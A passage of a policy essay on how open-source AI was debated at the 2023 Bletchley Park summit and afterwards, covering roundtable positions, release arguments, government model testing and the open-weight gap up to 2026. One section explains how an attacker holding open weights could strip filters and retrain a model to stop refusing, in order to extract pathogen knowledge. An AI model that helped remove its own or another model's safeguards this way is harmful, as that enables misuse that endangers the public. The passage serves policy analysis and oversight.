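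The omission looks deliberate. When the chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked which points had been hardest to agree, Clifford named open source first among three themes with "big unanswered questions". The others were how broadly to define safety and what to do about the divide between the few companies that make advanced AI and everyone who uses it. He said that open source had come up "in the communiqué and the roundtables". Since the final text of the communiqué, the Declaration, does not mention open source, he was presumably thinking of the negotiations. He declined to describe them but said that the drafters had to keep the text fairly general.

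The chairs' summaries from day one are more informative. Roundtable 2, on unpredictable leaps in capability, had open source on its agenda, and its summary has the longest passage on the subject. According to the UK government's notes, open models have "some benefits like transparency and enabling research", but nobody can withdraw one with dangerous capabilities after its release. The notes describe this as a matter of "particular concern" because of possible misuse, and include a call for an open discussion to balance the risks and benefits.

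Roundtable 6, on national policy, was due to cover "approaches to open-source AI models" along with licensing and monitoring, but its summary contains nothing specific on open models. The participants may have run out of time, or discussed the subject without reaching anything the chair could report. This was the session most likely to produce a recommendation to governments on open release, but it produced none.

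The other two mentions are brief. The summary of Roundtable 7, on international action, predicts that many more countries will soon host frontier systems, "including open-source models which can quickly spread". Such spread makes a model harder to control, but it helps countries that have none of their own. The scientists in Roundtable 8 wanted people to discuss open and closed release "but not too heatedly", and added that model size matters. The notes do not explain why, but the likely reason is that larger models tend to be more capable, so governments could focus on those and leave the small ones alone, which would have suited Stability AI. The scientists also called for "non-removable off switches", which would be hard to build into an open model because anyone with the file can alter it.

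On day two, Dowden chaired a roundtable on priorities for the next five years. Neither its summary nor the UK government's notes of the other two roundtables that day mention open models. The government's overall account of the event, *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), lists them sixth among eight subjects for future sessions. It records a debate over how open models "might pose particular risks for safety but might also promote innovation and transparency". The same list includes a suggestion that governments should in some circumstances presume a model dangerous until its developer has proved it safe, which could have affected open developers more than the discussion of open models itself.

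### Yi, Wu and Dowden

Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who chaired Roundtable 2, gave the clearest public statement of the doubts. In summing up his group's concerns, he said his generation of computer scientists had gained a lot from Linux and BSD, two families of free operating systems. ITPro quoted him as saying that with large AI models, "we have to think about whether the paradigm for open source can ...". He mentioned their "very large uncertainties" and asked how anyone could prevent misuse. Developers understand a large model less well at release than they would an operating system, and may still be discovering its abilities afterwards. He did not call for a ban, and because he was reporting for a group, it is hard to tell how much of this was his personal view.

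Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, took nearly the opposite line. In the official translation that Coulter, Sandle and James reported for Reuters, he called for global cooperation to "make AI technologies available to the public on open source terms". He also said that countries of every size have equal rights to develop and use AI. Henshall (2023), in *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, reported that Bill Drexel, a researcher at an American military affairs think tank, thought China benefits from open release and that the equal-rights remark alluded to US restrictions on chip exports. Free foreign models are valuable to a country that has trouble buying the chips to train its own.

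Dowden shared Wu's concern for poorer countries, though their interests differed. He told Politico, as Wodecki reported, that if AI was to spread to the developing world there was "a very high bar to restrict open source in any way". The official notes contain no sign that he said this in a session. His wording does not rule out restricting some models, and the large, unpredictable ones that troubled Yi would be the obvious candidates.

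### The arguments for and against open release

One argument against open release is that the developer loses most of its ways to control misuse once the weights are public. The company behind a closed model can refuse requests, look for suspicious patterns of use, ban a customer or fix a weakness that someone finds later. Before the summit, the government published a paper on safety practices that, according to Wiggin's *UK Department for Science Innovation Technology publishes paper on emerging processes*, found that keeping a model on the developer's own computers gives the company significantly more ways to deal with misuse than publishing it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) adds that people can retrain an open model to get round its built-in safeguards, and GovAI's *Frontier AI Regulation* warned that people can introduce dangerous abilities as well as uncover existing ones.

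Opponents also point out that publication is permanent, a concern Clifford summarised as "irreversible proliferation". Permanence alone is a weak objection, since a chemistry textbook can't be recalled either, but it becomes serious when the developer does not know what it is publishing. Roundtable 2 expected future systems to keep surprising their creators, and thought that the many ways of connecting a model to other systems would make the results hard to anticipate before release. An open developer therefore ought to know more about its model before release than a closed developer, which can take down a model it has underestimated.

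The models available in 2023 were not very dangerous yet. The participants in Roundtable 1 thought that GPT-4 and its equivalents made attacks "slightly easier" for less sophisticated people, and Clifford called the risk from current models relatively low. The case against open release was therefore mostly about future models.

Defenders of open release, including Mostaque, argue mainly that it allows outside scrutiny. Researchers who have the weights can run experiments that a chat window does not allow, check one another's results and publish without the developer's permission. An opponent could reply that scrutiny does not require publication, since the British government was already arranging access to closed models from three leading labs. That kind of arrangement works for a state institute but would not help a graduate student. A harder problem is that finding a fault in an open model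 does not repair the copies people have already downloaded.

Defenders also argue that open models help competition. Very few companies can afford to train a leading model. If everyone else must rent from them, those companies can set the prices and terms, and cut off customers they dislike. Open models reduce this dependence but don't end it, because people who download a model still need some rich organisation to train and publish the next one.

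Wu and Dowden had the argument from access in mind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives the example of farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a phone signal, because the model is small enough to run on the handset. Mozilla campaigns for open AI and picked a favorable case. Still, no closed service that runs on a distant computer could do the same, and it is hard to see what danger the cassava model poses.

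Much of the dispute is therefore about which models should be released openly. In 2023 GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, took a middle position. It considered open release of models behind the frontier "an important public good" but wanted much more restraint at the frontier. This position resembles the remark about size in Roundtable 8, and would probably have allowed nearly everything Stability AI had released by then. Applying it requires someone to find out which models are dangerous, preferably before they are public.

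### How would a government test an open model?

Clifford told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that governments testing a model before deployment should have access to it "in whatever mode it will be made available to the public". If people will use it through a chatbot, testers should at least be able to use the chatbot. If customers will be able to fine-tune it, meaning train it further on specialised data, testers should do that too. If the developer plans to publish the weights, he said, "the testing really needs to happen on the full model".

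Suppose a model has learned something that would help a person make a pathogen, and its developer has trained it to refuse questions on the subject. An attacker using the chatbot has to trick it into answering while the company's filters check its inputs and outputs. Testers who try the same tricks will get a fair idea of the danger. But if the developer publishes the weights, the attacker can run the model without filters, retrain it to stop refusing, train it on more biology, and keep trying for months unobserved. Testers who had only used the chatbot would have measured the refusals, which the attacker can remove, and learned little about what the model knows.

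The principle may be too lenient on closed models. GovAI expected increasingly sophisticated attempts to steal the most advanced ones, and a thief would also have the full weights. But the government was not asking the three leading labs for their weights. Clifford said this was because the labs were not giving the public access to them. By the same reasoning, the government would have needed the weights of any open model that Meta or Mistral, both parties to the testing agreement, planned to release. Clifford did not say whether it would ask for them.

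Stability AI was outside that agreement, and its image models would probably have escaped such testing anyway. The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper*, written for the summit, excluded narrow systems such as OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 3, and Stable Diffusion is the same kind of system. If Stability AI had built a language model powerful enough to qualify, it would have had to give government testers a complete copy before release. That would have been less of a sacrifice than for OpenAI, since Stability AI would have been about to publish the file anyway. The paperwork and the waiting would have been more of a burden. Clifford described the access agreements as hugely complex and said that OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 after finishing it. A delay that long would be hard for a start-up short of money.

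A bad test result would have hurt Stability AI more than the delay. If testers found that a closed model could help with a cyber-attack, its developer might add filters or restrict the feature to vetted customers, and then release it. To release an open model with the same problem, Stability AI would have had to remove the ability from the weights thoroughly enough that retraining would not easily restore it. Otherwise, it would have had to offer the model only through its own hosted service or withhold it. Even a good result would be less reassuring for an open model than for a closed one, because testers cannot try every dataset someone might later train it on.

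Releasing a model openly also makes it unclear who should be tested. Clifford defended the focus on large developers by saying that "safety has to happen at the model layer", and that small businesses would not build their own models. But a small business that retrains an open model changes that layer. A government could hardly test every retrained version, so whoever tests the original would have to anticipate what thousands of other people might do with it.

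### What happened after Bletchley

The organisers had left the debate for the next summits, in South Korea and France. Brock, of OpenUK, expected open source to feature at the Korean meeting in May 2024. In Computing's *How the UK can stay one move ahead in AI policy chess*, she wrote that Sunak had firmly backed open source ten days earlier. As a campaigner, she may have overstated his support, but her account fits what Dowden had said.

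The countries at Bletchley also commissioned a survey of the science from Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist, and this grew into a regular series. The latest full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and many others, 2026), drew on more than 100 experts. IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions* highlights its finding that misuse is harder to prevent and trace with open-weight models, as open models are now usually called. According to a summary in the newsletter Pascal's Chatbot Q&As, open weights help people adapt models to minority languages and keep sensitive data on their own devices, but safeguards are easier to remove and nobody can recall the weights once they are released. Roundtable 2 had taken the same position in less detail.

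Open models have changed far more since the summit than the arguments about them. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* compared Llama 2, Meta's 2023 open model, with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was not OpenAI's best model at the time of the summit. Llama 2 scored 39.9 on a composite of four benchmarks and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7. Open models closed that gap in July 2024. By November 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

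Other measurements give somewhat longer delays. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average gap of four months since January 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a wider gap in cybersecurity, where misuse is a particular worry. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, so estimates based on public tests may understate how far behind open models are.

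Shortly before the summit, the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023) predicted that open-source models would "almost certainly improve behind the Frontier". They did, but a model three months behind the frontier in December 2026 is far more capable than GPT-4. If governments had adopted GovAI's middle position and exempted everything behind the frontier, they would now be exempting models much stronger than any that existed at the time of the summit. An exemption makes more sense if it depends on a fixed level of dangerous capability rather than on how far a model trails the frontier.

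Governments have mostly continued to allow open release. Mozilla reported that Washington debated banning open weights in the summer of 2026 but decided against it. In Britain, Computer Weekly's *Government aims to make UK top spot for open source AI* reported that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was offering open-source developers funding for computing power. China has become less predictable. Tech Policy Press's *Will China crack down on open weight models* argued that its government embraces open models but has not decided how to balance them against security. According to The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, Reuters reported in 2026 that officials had met privately with Chinese labs to discuss restricting foreign access to their frontier models, although two Chinese start-ups, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, were still releasing large open ones.
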